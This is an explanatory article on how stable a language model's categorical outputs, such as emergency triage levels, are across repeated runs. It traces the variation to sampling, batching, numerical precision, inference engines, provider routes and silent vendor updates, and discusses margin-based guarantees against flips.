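# How stable are a language model's categorical decisions, compared with its free text, from one run to the next?

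## Model outputs that vary between runs, and outputs that trigger actions

A large language model is a program that continues text. People use these models to write, summarize, and sort things into categories. For example, a hospital might give a model the notes on a patient and ask how urgent the case is. A run is one complete generation from one input. Two runs with the same input, model, and settings can produce different outputs, which is called nondeterminism. The second run may only reword the first if the output is a paragraph, but if the output is a category that triggers an action, a change between runs can change what happens to a person.

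### How an input becomes text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an input, the model computes one number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier next token. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, a study of how much models vary when they reason about medical cases, write it this way:

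p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes logits for the next position from the input plus everything generated so far, and this repeats until the text ends. Since each step depends on the ones before it, one different token early on can change the rest of the text.

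Temperature (T) controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely token. Suppose the model can choose only between two tokens, "2" and "3", and the logit of "2" is higher by 0.2. Softmax gives them probabilities of 55% and 45% at T = 1, 60% and 40% at T = 0.5, and 88% and 12% at T = 0.1. So even at a temperature most people would consider very low, about one run in eight returns "3". Operators can also exclude unlikely tokens. Shyr and colleagues, for example, set T to 0.5 and sampled only from the 30 most likely tokens at each position.

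The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software usually skips the random draw at that setting and always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy choice. Greedy choice would give the same text in every run if the logits were always identical, but small numerical differences in the computation can shift them and change which token is chosen when the top two are nearly tied.

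A language model usually produces a category by the same process it uses to write free text. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026) explain in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* that a model that must answer with 0 or 1 generates the digit by next-token prediction, not by looking up a fixed class in an internal table. It samples "2" or "3" in the same way that it samples "pain" or "discomfort" in the middle of a sentence. If the prompt asks for an explanation before the category, the category also depends on the explanation generated in that run.

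Some systems use software that blocks every token that isn't on the list of options. This guarantees a valid category, but the category can still change from one run to the next. Other systems use a decision model, which is built to return one option with a probability and no prose.

### Kinds of output, and who acts on them

A categorical output is one option from a fixed list, such as "emergency" or "not emergency". When the options have an order, as levels of urgency do, the output is also ordinal, and the size of a change matters. Going from level 2 to level 3 is a smaller change than going from level 2 to level 5. A free-text output is an answer in the model's own words. Many systems return both a level and a paragraph explaining it.

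Outputs also differ in how they are used. Software may act on an output directly, for instance by putting a patient in a queue, or a person may read it first and decide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this difference in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026), a discussion paper that is not yet draft guidance. According to a summary by the law firm Covington (2026), the paper's framework rates a software function by what it does, from giving information to taking action on its own, and by what follows if someone relies on a wrong output. Risk generally rises with the function's autonomy and with the severity of those consequences.

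So the same "3" can sit at different points on that scale, depending on what the hospital has connected it to. Having a person read the output first gives some protection, but how much depends on the conditions. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions still treats time-critical use as a sign of higher risk, according to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026). The agency's reason is that clinicians without time to weigh other information are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to go along with the machine's output. Triage is time-critical almost by definition, so a nurse who glances at a level on a screen between two arrivals may, in effect, be passing it on unchecked.

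### One patient, two levels

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency when they arrive. The usual scale for it in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use it. The nurse works through four questions in order:

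- A. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, level 1.
- B. Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
- C. How many different types of resource (lab tests, imaging, intravenous fluids and so on) will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
- D. Are the vital signs outside the safe range? For an adult the limits are a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20, or blood oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders and may move the patient up.

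One of the handbook's practice cases is a 34-year-old woman with abdominal pain, vomiting and constipation. She will need lab tests, fluids and perhaps a CT scan, so she is level 3 under question C. Her heart rate is 102, two beats per minute over the limit, and her other vital signs are in range. The Emergency Nurses Association leaves her at level 3. But the same chapter ends by recommending that patients be moved from level 3 to level 2 when high-risk vital signs stay out of range, so one could argue for level 2.

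Suppose a hospital gives her notes to a language model twice, and the first run returns level 2 and the second returns level 3. This is a flip, a change of category between two runs of the same input.

A flip matters if it crosses an action threshold, the point on a scale where the action changes. For a level 2 patient, the triage nurse usually alerts the treatment area at once, and treatment should start rapidly. A level 3 patient is considered stable and can generally wait, so a flip between these two levels almost certainly matters in any department. ESI sets no waiting times for its levels, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, so each hospital decides what each level triggers. Some departments use the levels to send patients to treatment areas outside the main department. In departments that don't, a flip between levels 4 and 5 may change nothing.

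The run that returned level 2 for the 34-year-old over-triaged her, meaning that it assigned a more urgent level than she needs. The burden falls mostly on whoever else is waiting for the bed. The handbook describes another patient, a 28-year-old who also has generalized abdominal pain. Her last period was eight weeks ago, her heart rate is 120, she is breathing 22 times a minute and her blood pressure is 92/50. The Emergency Nurses Association moves her up from level 3 to level 2 because she may be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. A run that left her at level 3 would under-triage her, and she might spend the next hour in a waiting room. Both mistakes are off by one level and cross the same threshold, so a count of flips would treat them as equal, even though the second is plainly more dangerous.

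If one run assigns a patient Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level 2 and another assigns level 3, the two can't be averaged to 2.5. The Emergency Nurses Association points out that ESI levels are ordinal data and have no meaningful average.

### Agreement between runs is not correctness

Shyr and colleagues use the FDA's definitions of two terms from measurement science. Repeatability is "the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions", and reproducibility is the same closeness under different conditions that the tester has specified in advance. Running one prompt a hundred times with fixed settings measures repeatability. To measure reproducibility, the tester changes a condition, such as the server or the prompt. Shyr and colleagues changed the prompt, using five that each call for a different style of diagnostic reasoning.

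Measurement science defines "same conditions" more strictly than most people who test software. The French institute AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* page requires the same procedure, operators, system and place, and a short period of time. It puts repeats spread over a long time in a separate, intermediate class. The time limit matters for models hosted by a vendor, because the vendor may change the underlying system without telling anyone. A test in March and another in June can't safely be treated as repeats, even with identical settings.

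In draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to include an evaluation of repeatability and reproducibility in their study results, where feasible and appropriate.

Accuracy, by contrast, is whether the output is right. The JCGM's international vocabulary of measurement covers repeatability and reproducibility together under *measurement precision*, and notes that some people mistakenly use "precision" to mean accuracy. A model that returned level 3 for the 28-year-old in all of 100 runs would have perfect repeatability but would be wrong every time.

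If a patient has one correct level and two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Barrie and colleagues therefore treat stability as a necessary but not sufficient condition for accuracy, and suggest checking it before paying experts to label cases by hand.

Shyr and colleagues found that neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy. They ran three models (ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and a small Llama) on 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 90 real cases of rare disease, with five prompts and 100 runs of each combination, for 912,000 generations in all. The models are now old, the accuracy figures came from an earlier study of the exam questions, and the outputs were free-text diagnoses rather than triage levels. The result may therefore not carry over to a current model that assigns ESI levels, though the example of the 28-year-old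 who gets the same wrong level a hundred times doesn't depend on it.

People often get these decisions wrong. The handbook cites studies in which ESI users assigned the right level 59% of the time, and another in which nurses' accuracy at question B, which separates level 2 from the rest, was about 43%.

### What "more fragile than prose" could mean

Barrie and colleagues come close to claiming that a model's categories are less stable than its prose. They write that small shifts in probability are especially salient for discrete outputs, because such shifts can change the final label. People can mean at least three things by this claim, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

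If they mean that the category changes more often than the prose, that is almost certainly false when outputs are compared word for word. When the software draws tokens at random, two runs of a long paragraph will hardly ever match exactly, while two runs of a one-token category often will. If the comparison is of meaning instead, the answer depends on how one scores meaning. For instance, "The diagnosis is meningitis" and "Diagnosis is meningitis", an example from Shyr and colleagues, give the same diagnosis in different words.

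A change of category may matter more than a change of wording, even if it is rare. A note that says "abdominal pain" in one run and "pain in the abdomen" in the next leads to the same care, but a move from triage level 2 to level 3 may change that care. This does not always hold. A second run might leave a raised heart rate out of the summary, so that the doctor reading it would not know about it, while a change between levels 4 and 5 may affect nobody.

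A change of category may also be harder to notice. A bare "3" doesn't show that another run would have returned "2", whereas a paragraph might mention that the heart rate is slightly high and the case borderline. In ordinary use the model runs only once per patient, so nobody sees the other result. The FDA's draft guidance makes a related point, that users may be less likely to notice a device's performance shifting over time when the device is part of a highly automated process with little human interaction. In testing, though, changes of category are easier to detect than changes in text. A program can quickly check ten thousand pairs of levels for equality, but comparing paragraphs requires a similarity score and a judgment about what the score means.

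## Finding where the variation comes from

When two runs give the same patient different levels, a tester needs to know which part of the system caused the difference, because the remedies differ. A hospital that rents its model from a vendor can't access most of these parts. The table lists six sources of variation in the order to check them. Sampling comes first because, while it is on, it hides variation from the other five.

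| Source | What varies | How to isolate it | Can a commercial customer control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random draw of each token | Compare temperature 0 with the planned setting | On some models only |
| Batching | How many requests the server processes together | Send requests one at a time, then many at once | No |
| Numerical precision | How many digits the computation keeps | Compare 32-bit with 16-bit arithmetic | Rarely |
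| Engine and hardware | The software and chips that run the model | Match prompts and default settings, then swap one component | No |
| Provider route | The company or service that delivers the model | Send the same requests by two routes at the same hours | Yes, by choosing the route |
| Silent updates | Anything the vendor changes over time | Compare runs within a day with runs on different days | Partly, by requesting a dated version |

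Sampling and batching can change the output from run to run on an unchanged system. Precision, engine and hardware stay fixed on a hospital's own server, so they explain differences between two installations but not between runs on the same one. Behind a commercial service, though, they may change between two requests without the customer knowing.

### Sampling

If the hospital runs the model itself, it can set the temperature to 0, and any variation that disappears came from sampling. Many commercial services no longer allow this test. In October 2026, Suzuki sent repeated requests to seven models from three providers (*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected the temperature setting. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted it, but according to Google's documentation,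 they ignore it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model, ran at temperature 0.

A model may still be sampling even if a request to set its temperature to 0 returns no error. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, reports this problem with OpenAI's reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer. A request that sets their temperature fails if it goes directly to OpenAI. The same request succeeds through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, but the setting has no effect. DeepSeek's documentation says that its reasoning model also accepts the setting, with no effect. Sometimes whether the temperature can be set depends on another setting. In *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026), the temperature of GPT-5.4 could be set to 0 only after reasoning was turned off.

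Some services also accept a seed, a number that starts the random generator at the same point each time. The same seed repeats the random draws, but a draw can still select a different token if the logits have changed between runs. The providers used for *Linear-LLM-SCM* describe their seeds as best-effort only.

If a service rejects or ignores the temperature setting, a tester outside the company can't separate the variation due to sampling from the variation due to the sources below it. The tester can still measure the total variation, which may be enough to decide whether the system is fit to act, but doesn't show how to reduce that variation.

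### Why temperature 0 still gives different output

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The hardware rounds the result after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models. The smallest number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078.

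- Small numbers first: 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is more than halfway to 1.0078, so it rounds up to 1.0078.
- The 1 first: 1 + 0.0016 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Then 1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

Because of rounding, the same three numbers can add up to 1.0078 or to 1, depending on the order in which they are added. A model computes every logit through a long series of such sums, many with thousands of terms.

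The order in which numbers are added depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process requests in batches because a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores, and one request can't keep them all busy. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum from beginning to end. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial totals. This is faster, but it adds the numbers in a different order.

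The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service. A triage nurse's request might share a batch with one other request at three in the morning and with thirty at noon. This difference in batch size can change the rounding, and therefore the logits, even though none of the other users' text enters the nurse's request.

The shift changes a greedy choice only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show an example in which two answers to the same question diverged at such a point. In one answer, the next token was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, it was "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

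Horace He set out this chain of causes in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). He tested Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". At temperature 0, 1,000 runs of 1,000 tokens each produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Those 8 runs can account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so nearly all the variety came from later near-ties. Replacing the summing routines with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, made all 1,000 runs identical.

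### The rival explanation: concurrent threads

Many programmers had a simpler explanation, which was that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, they finish in an unpredictable order, and the GPU adds the numbers in whatever order they arrive. Willison (2025), in a blog post about He's article, recalls having believed this "like many others". Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order of addition to thread scheduling, and He's article quotes them as an example of this view.

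He objects that the explanation requires atomic adds, operations in which cores add to a shared total as each one finishes. The computation that turns an input into logits typically contains none, because programmers can combine partial sums in a fixed order with almost no loss of speed. As a check, He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) likewise got identical logits whenever they repeated the same serving setup.

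Yuan and colleagues compared different batch sizes and GPUs instead of repeating one setup, so we can't use their measurements to choose between the two explanations. The experiment with batch-invariant routines supports He's explanation, because the variation disappeared while threads were still running concurrently. His explanation therefore seems right for ordinary serving software, though there are exceptions. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) reports one in LMDeploy, a serving program in which threads race to pick a token whenever two logits are exactly equal.

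If batching is the cause, a tester who is a server's only user should get stable output at temperature 0 until other requests arrive, whereas the output would vary even without other requests if threads were the cause.

Suzuki ran nearly this test with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, on a single server. Eight programs sent requests at the same time, running each of 70 prompts five times. With ordinary routines, the text varied on 58 prompts and the category on 5. With batch-invariant routines, all five outputs for each prompt were identical and matched the output from requests sent one at a time. Suzuki's employer sells a system built on this kind of serving, but the comparison changed only one setting, and a second model showed the same pattern.

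A quiet server is still an imperfect control. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) points out that vLLM, a widely used serving program, sizes part of its working memory according to how much GPU memory is free at start-up. Batches can therefore form differently after a restart, even if the tester sends the same requests.

### How far the probabilities move

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on token probabilities instead of on finished text. They put exam questions to four open-weight models on four types of GPU, running each question 50 times in batches with other questions, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position. Most of these tokens had almost no chance of being chosen. For about 90% of the recorded probabilities, the highest and lowest values in the 50 runs were less than 0.01% apart, but the variation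 was significant when a token's probability was between 0.1 and 0.9.

Softmax explains the pattern, because the same change in logits moves a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%. With two candidate tokens, increasing the gap between their logits by 0.1 moves a probability of 50% to about 52.5%, but a probability of 99% to only about 99.1%. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts at every probability level. The amount of variation was also similar across the models and GPUs, and it grew with batch size.

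Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester may therefore be able to estimate the risk from the probabilities in a single run. Where a service reports probabilities, this would save a lot of computing compared with many repeated runs. They tested only models of at most 12 billion parameters, each on one GPU and in one number format, so it would be wise to check the estimate against some repeated runs.

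They also argue, correctly, that these shifts matter when the temperature is above 0, but the shifts will usually be hard to see in a flip test. If sampling already returns "3" in 45% of runs, a shift that raises this to 47% will change the test's result very little.

### Numerical precision

More digits make rounding errors smaller, so they reverse fewer near-ties. In the example above, FP32, the 32-bit format, gives the same total for both orders. To test how much this helps, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy choice in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

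The variation was largest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. In BF16, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points. In FP16, another 16-bit format that keeps more digits, it was 5.74 points, and in FP32 it was zero. The length of a typical answer varied by about 9,000 tokens in BF16. With only 30 problems, one changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about one point.

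Models that answered without long reasoning varied less, with standard deviations below two points on AIME'24. A longer chain of reasoning has more points where the top two tokens can be nearly tied in probability, and Yuan and colleagues found that such near-ties are often present in reasoning models. This is a concern for anyone who asks a model to reason at length before it gives a triage level.

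Even with FP32, three of the four models still had small deviations on the 500 problems. Some testers can't use FP32, because it needs twice the memory and some serving programs don't support it. Commercial customers usually can't choose the precision and may not know which one is in use. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* warns that providers may offer one model name at several levels of precision. The study used a single provider and precision, because a change partway through would have looked just like an effect of the experiment.

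### Inference engine and hardware

An inference engine is the program that loads a model and generates text with it. Pape and colleagues compared five engines with a reference implementation, using five open-weight models and four benchmarks. They kept the weights, prompts and GPU the same, set the temperature to 0, and ran each request alone, so neither sampling nor batching could cause differences between the outputs.

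DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.47% on a set of school mathematics problems with the reference implementation and 61.87% with Ollama, an engine popular for running models on personal computers. Ollama's answers differed from the reference on more than 360 of the 1,319 questions. Each engine returned the same score with all twelve seeds that Pape and colleagues tried, so a tester who only repeated runs on one engine could easily have concluded that the model was stable.

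Much of the gap came from Ollama's prompt handling and default settings rather than from rounding. Ollama added an extra token at the start of each prompt, even with the option that should have prevented this. It also applied a default penalty on repeated words, which interferes with step-by-step reasoning. Removing the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points, and removing the extra token raised it by 7.35. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) reports a similar problem with LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, whose handling of the prompt changed scores even with the same engine and weights. So a tester should compare the exact tokens that reach the model and every default setting before attributing a gap to rounding.

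Some differences remain after that. Pape and colleagues found that prefix caching, which reuses earlier work on a shared opening passage, could change a score by several points because it alters how the engine divides its sums. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that swapping only the routine that computes attention changed the text on 39 to 55% of prompts. Final answers change less often than text. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) ran one model on two engines, and the answer changed on 24 of the 227 requests (about 11%) that both had answered in a readable form.

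The type of GPU matters too. When Suzuki moved a batch-invariant system from one GPU model to another, 30 of 650 categories changed although the prompts were identical. A second machine with the new GPU model gave exactly the same results as the first machine with it. A hospital that runs its own model can record its engine, settings and GPU type and keep them fixed, but a customer of a commercial service usually can't find out what they are.

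### Provider route

Different companies can serve the same model. A hospital might use a Claude model through Anthropic, through Amazon, or through a router such as OpenRouter, which picks a provider for each request. Each route has its own engine, hardware, batching and precision, so changing the route changes several of the earlier sources of variation at once.

*Same Prompt, Different Answer* (Rover, Siqueira and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial services with models run on a local machine in 4,104 experiments, at temperature 0 and with fixed seeds where possible. According to the abstract, the commercial models reproduced their own outputs 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the local models. The outputs that differed were close in meaning, as measured by an automatic similarity score.

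That gap is partly due to differences between the models. The local ones were small, and the commercial ones included GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perplexity's Sonar, which had the lowest scores, searches the web before answering, so its full input can change between runs. The commercial models also differed widely from each other. When extracting fixed fields from a scientific abstract, DeepSeek's chat model reached 80% and GPT-4 about 44%.

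To reduce this problem, Rover and colleagues ran the open weights of Llama 3 8B both locally and through Together AI, a commercial host. They concluded that the variation comes from the complexity of a production service, not from the cloud as such. They also sent prompts to the local model in two formats and got identical results, which ruled out prompt format as an explanation.

A commercial customer's main control is the choice of route, which can matter. Suzuki found that Claude Haiku 4.5 varied much more through Anthropic's own service than through Amazon's. A customer who uses a router should set it to use a single provider if it allows that, and otherwise log which provider handled each request.

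### Silent updates

To detect changes that a vendor makes under an unchanged model name, a tester can send the same inputs several times in one day and again on later days, at the same hours so that traffic is roughly comparable. If the results match within each day but differ between days, something has probably changed on the vendor's side. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash's categories stayed the same within each of two days but changed on one or two prompts overnight.

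Sometimes the vendor announces the change, but the customer's software keeps running without an error. According to Google's release notes for October 8, 2026, which Suzuki cites, requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash now go automatically to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A hospital that had chosen temperature 0 for the older model would now be using a model on which that setting has no effect.

If the vendor offers dated version names, using one protects against a change of model but not necessarily against a change of engine or hardware. Pape and colleagues recommend that customers repeat important tests and record the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every setting and any system fingerprint, a code that some services return to identify the configuration behind a response.

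## Why a small change can flip a category

A tiny shift in a language model's probabilities either leaves its chosen category the same or switches it to a different one. Which of these happens depends mostly on how close the top two options were before the shift.

### Near-ties under greedy choice

Suppose a triage model with greedy choice gives level 2 a logit of 2.00 and level 3 a logit of 1.98. If these are the only options, softmax turns the logits into probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%, and the model returns level 2. On the next run the server is busier, and the larger batch raises the logit of level 3 by 0.03, to 2.01. The probability of level 3 is now 50.2%, so the model returns level 3. Each probability changed by less than one percentage point, but the patient may now be sent to the waiting room instead of a treatment bed.

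If level 3 had started with a logit of 0, the same increase would have left level 2 ahead, by 87.8% to 12.2% instead of 88.1% to 11.9%.

The margin is the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. It is 1 percentage point in the first example and 76 points in the second, but the model outputs "2" in both.

### Disagreement under sampling

When the software samples, two runs can disagree even if the probabilities don't move at all. The chance that both runs return a given category is the square of its probability, so the chance that they return different categories is one minus the sum of the squares:

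D = 1 − Σ_k p_k²

Here p_k is the probability of category k, and D is the probability that two runs disagree. If the model has a 90% chance of assigning a patient level 2 and a 10% chance of assigning level 3, D is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. For a 55/45 split, D is 0.495, close to the 0.5 for two fair coin tosses.

A wide margin therefore does much less to keep a category stable under sampling than under greedy choice. Greedy choice would return level 2 for the 90/10 patient in every run unless something moved the probabilities by 40 points. It would also return level 2 every time for the 55/45 patient if nothing moved the probabilities, so repeated runs would not show how close the decision was.

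### Scales with more cut points

A yes-or-no answer has one cut point, and the five ESI levels have four. With more cut points on the same scale, more patients will be close to one of them, so a shift of a given size should flip more categories.

Kasa and colleagues saw some sign of this in classifiers that rate film reviews, though the counts were very small. The same change in batch size flipped 2 of 64 assigned categories when there were two options and 4 or 5 of 64 when there were five, even though the logits moved only about half as much with five options.

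Barrie and colleagues found mixed results when they had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, label the same texts 30 times. Sorting survey answers into 12 political issues was less stable than sorting them into 6, but much of the instability in both tasks disappeared once they removed badly formatted answers. Placing party manifestos on a ten-point scale from left to right was highly stable. However, their measure for that scale used squared differences, so one-point changes counted for little. Such changes would matter in a hospital where levels 2 and 3 lead to different care.

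### Reasoning before the category

When a model reasons before it answers, a small difference early in its reasoning can also change the category. If two wordings are almost equally likely, one run might describe a heart rate of 102 as "slightly raised" and another as "abnormal". The rest of the reasoning may then lead to level 3 in the first run and level 2 in the second.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly reasoning text determines a model's answer. They gave seven open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions that 100 people had each answered, and inserted the reasoning from one model into another. The choice of reasoning text explained about 99% of the variance in accuracy, and the choice of model explained almost none. Most of the effect came from the end of the text, which often states a conclusion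 that the models then followed. On one set of questions, the reasoning explained 18% of the variance when they cut it off after seven tenths, 65% after nine tenths, and 99.5% when they kept all of it.

Chen and colleagues compared different models, not repeated runs of one model, but their result suggests that the margin at the final token can be misleading. Suppose the reasoning favors level 2 in 70% of runs and level 3 in 30%, and the model then follows its reasoning with 99% probability. The answer would look almost certain at the final token of each run, yet two runs would disagree about 42% of the time. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), a study of AI agents, found that two runs of the same task agreed in 90 to 99% of cases without reasoning and 65 to 94% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, with 77% agreement without reasoning and 81% with it.

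### How often changes on the server flip a category

In their main experiment, Kasa and colleagues trained 180 small text classifiers, using four designs, three sizes and three random seeds on each of five datasets. Two of the designs use the architecture of BERT, an older type of model for analyzing text, and two use that of GPT-2, an early language model. One of the GPT-2 designs predicts a category token, much as a chatbot does when it answers "2". The other, which they call fully generative, compares how probable the whole input text would be under each category.

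The study kept each trained model and each text fixed and changed how the server processed them. It left out 22 models that did little better than guessing. Repeating the same conditions always gave identical logits, so every flip came from a change in conditions.

| Change on the server | Categories that flipped, on average | Highest rate in one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Padding (how far the server fills up short texts) | 10.3% | 67.1% |
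| Numerical precision | 1.6% | 40.4% |
| Move from a GPU at full precision to an ordinary processor with 8-bit integers | 1.5% | 38.6% |
| Batch size | 0.02% | 5.2% |
| Position of the text within the batch | 0% | 0% |
| Content of the other texts in the batch | 0% | 0% |

The effect of batch size depended on numerical precision. In FP32, changing the batch size flipped none of 226,104 categories and moved the probabilities by less than 0.001 percentage points. In BF16, it moved the probabilities for one text by 56.7 points.

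That text had a wide margin and kept its category. With three or more options, even the 56.7-point shift can favor the option that is already ahead, for instance by raising it from 40% to 96.7%. Flips were most common among near-ties. In BF16, a new batch size changed the category of 30.6% of texts with a margin below 1 point, but only 0.18% of those with a margin of 25 points or more.

A stable category is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities are stable. This matters if a hospital acts on the probability itself, for instance by calling a doctor whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 80%. When Kasa and colleagues lowered the precision from FP32 to BF16, actions that depended on such a threshold changed in 3.1% of comparisons, more often than the categories did.

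The flip rate also depended on the classifier's design. Moving to an ordinary processor flipped about 0.3% of categories for the standard BERT design, 2% for the design that predicts a category token, and 5.6% for the fully generative one. The fully generative design sums a score over every token of the input, so small errors can add up as the text gets longer.

### The margin certificate

Kasa and colleagues also prove a rule for when a shift can't flip a category, which they call a margin certificate. It measures the size of the shift by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in all the probabilities, ignoring their signs:

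TV = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

Here p_k and q_k are the probabilities of category k before and after the shift. If the margin before the shift exceeds 2 × TV, the most probable category stays the same.

Probabilities add up to one, so any probability one category loses goes to the others, and no single category can gain or lose more than TV. In the worst case, the first choice loses TV and the second gains TV, which narrows the gap between them by 2 × TV. If the gap was wider than that, the first choice is still ahead.

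For example, suppose levels 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities of 55%, 30% and 15%, so the margin is 25 points. On a busy server, they become 50%, 34% and 16%. The changes are 5, 4 and 1 points, so TV is half their sum, or 5 points. The certificate guarantees the category because the 25-point margin is more than twice the TV. If the margin had been 6 points, a shift of this size might have flipped the category.

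The proof shows that a flip requires a margin of at most 2 × TV, but a margin that small does not guarantee a flip. In one set of BF16 tests, all 375 flips met this condition, but only 56.5% of the texts that met it flipped.

The tester also has to know TV, which requires running the text under both conditions. In practice, a hospital would need to estimate the largest likely shift from a sample of repeated runs and allow for larger ones. The certificate applies only when the system returns the most probable category. If the system samples instead, the 90/10 patient still gets two different levels in 18% of pairs of runs.

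### Padding, where a wide margin doesn't help

Padding can shift a model's scores by more than any margin between categories. Servers add blank tokens to the shorter texts in a batch so that all have the same length. GPT-2 learned a separate set of numbers for each position in a text. If the blanks go on the left, every real word moves to a later position and gets different numbers, so the model receives a different input even though the text is the same.

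In the GPT-2 designs, changing the amount of padding flipped about 20% of categories. It flipped none in the BERT designs, where the padding goes on the right and the real words stay in place. Padding also flipped 363 of 120,751 confident decisions, meaning those with a logit gap of at least 4 (about 98% to 2% if there are two options). Lowering the precision and moving to an ordinary processor flipped none in 3.65 million comparisons with gaps that wide.

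Most current language models probably don't have this problem, because they use the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. Kasa and colleagues tested one of them, Qwen3, with blanks on the left, and found no flips in 29,463 comparisons. But other faults can change the input in a similar way, such as the extra token that Ollama added to every prompt. A wide margin may not protect against that either.

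Each cause needed its own remedy:

- **Padding:** numbering only the real words removed the flips, provided that the model had learned from texts numbered in the same way. When Kasa and colleagues applied the new numbering to 15 finished GPT-2 models, the flips nearly vanished, but five of the models began to give every text the same category. Those five were perfectly stable and useless.
- **Batch size:** batch-invariant routines worked here too, but large batches took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long.
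- **8-bit integers:** some systems choose the rounding scale from all the numbers in a batch, which lets the content of other users' texts affect the result. This is an exception to the last row of the table. In batches of 256, it flipped 14 of 384 categories in GPT-2 classifiers. A fixed scale removed the effect.
- **Remaining near-ties:** the server can rerun texts with narrow margins alone and at full precision. In a test of one classifier on 1,274 texts, rerunning 22% of them caught all 44 flips.

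The percentages come from small classifiers that process a text once, without reasoning, so they are a poor guide to how often a current language model would switch categories. The certificate should also apply to current models, since its proof doesn't depend on the type of model.

### Checking the account against Jev's verdicts

If this account is right, small shifts should flip only cases close to a tie. Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, makes this easy to check because it returns a probability for each option. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran Jev five times on 819 judgments of whether a student's chemistry answer met a criterion. About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and all of these had a mean probability within 0.1 of 0.5.

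The probabilities themselves changed far more often. Depending on the wording of the question, only 4 to 36% of judgments had exactly the same probability in all five runs.

This is partly arithmetic. A yes-or-no verdict changes only when its probability crosses 0.5, so small shifts can flip it only if the mean is near 0.5. Jev's shifts are small in other tests too. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports sending 50 requests twice. All 50 decisions stayed the same, while the probability moved by 0.014 on average and 0.070 at most. With two options, a change of 0.070 is also the total variation distance, so a margin above 0.14 (a split wider than 57/43) would have been enough to prevent a flip. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a rerun four days later reproduced 99 of 100 verdicts, with a mean total variation distance of 0.02.

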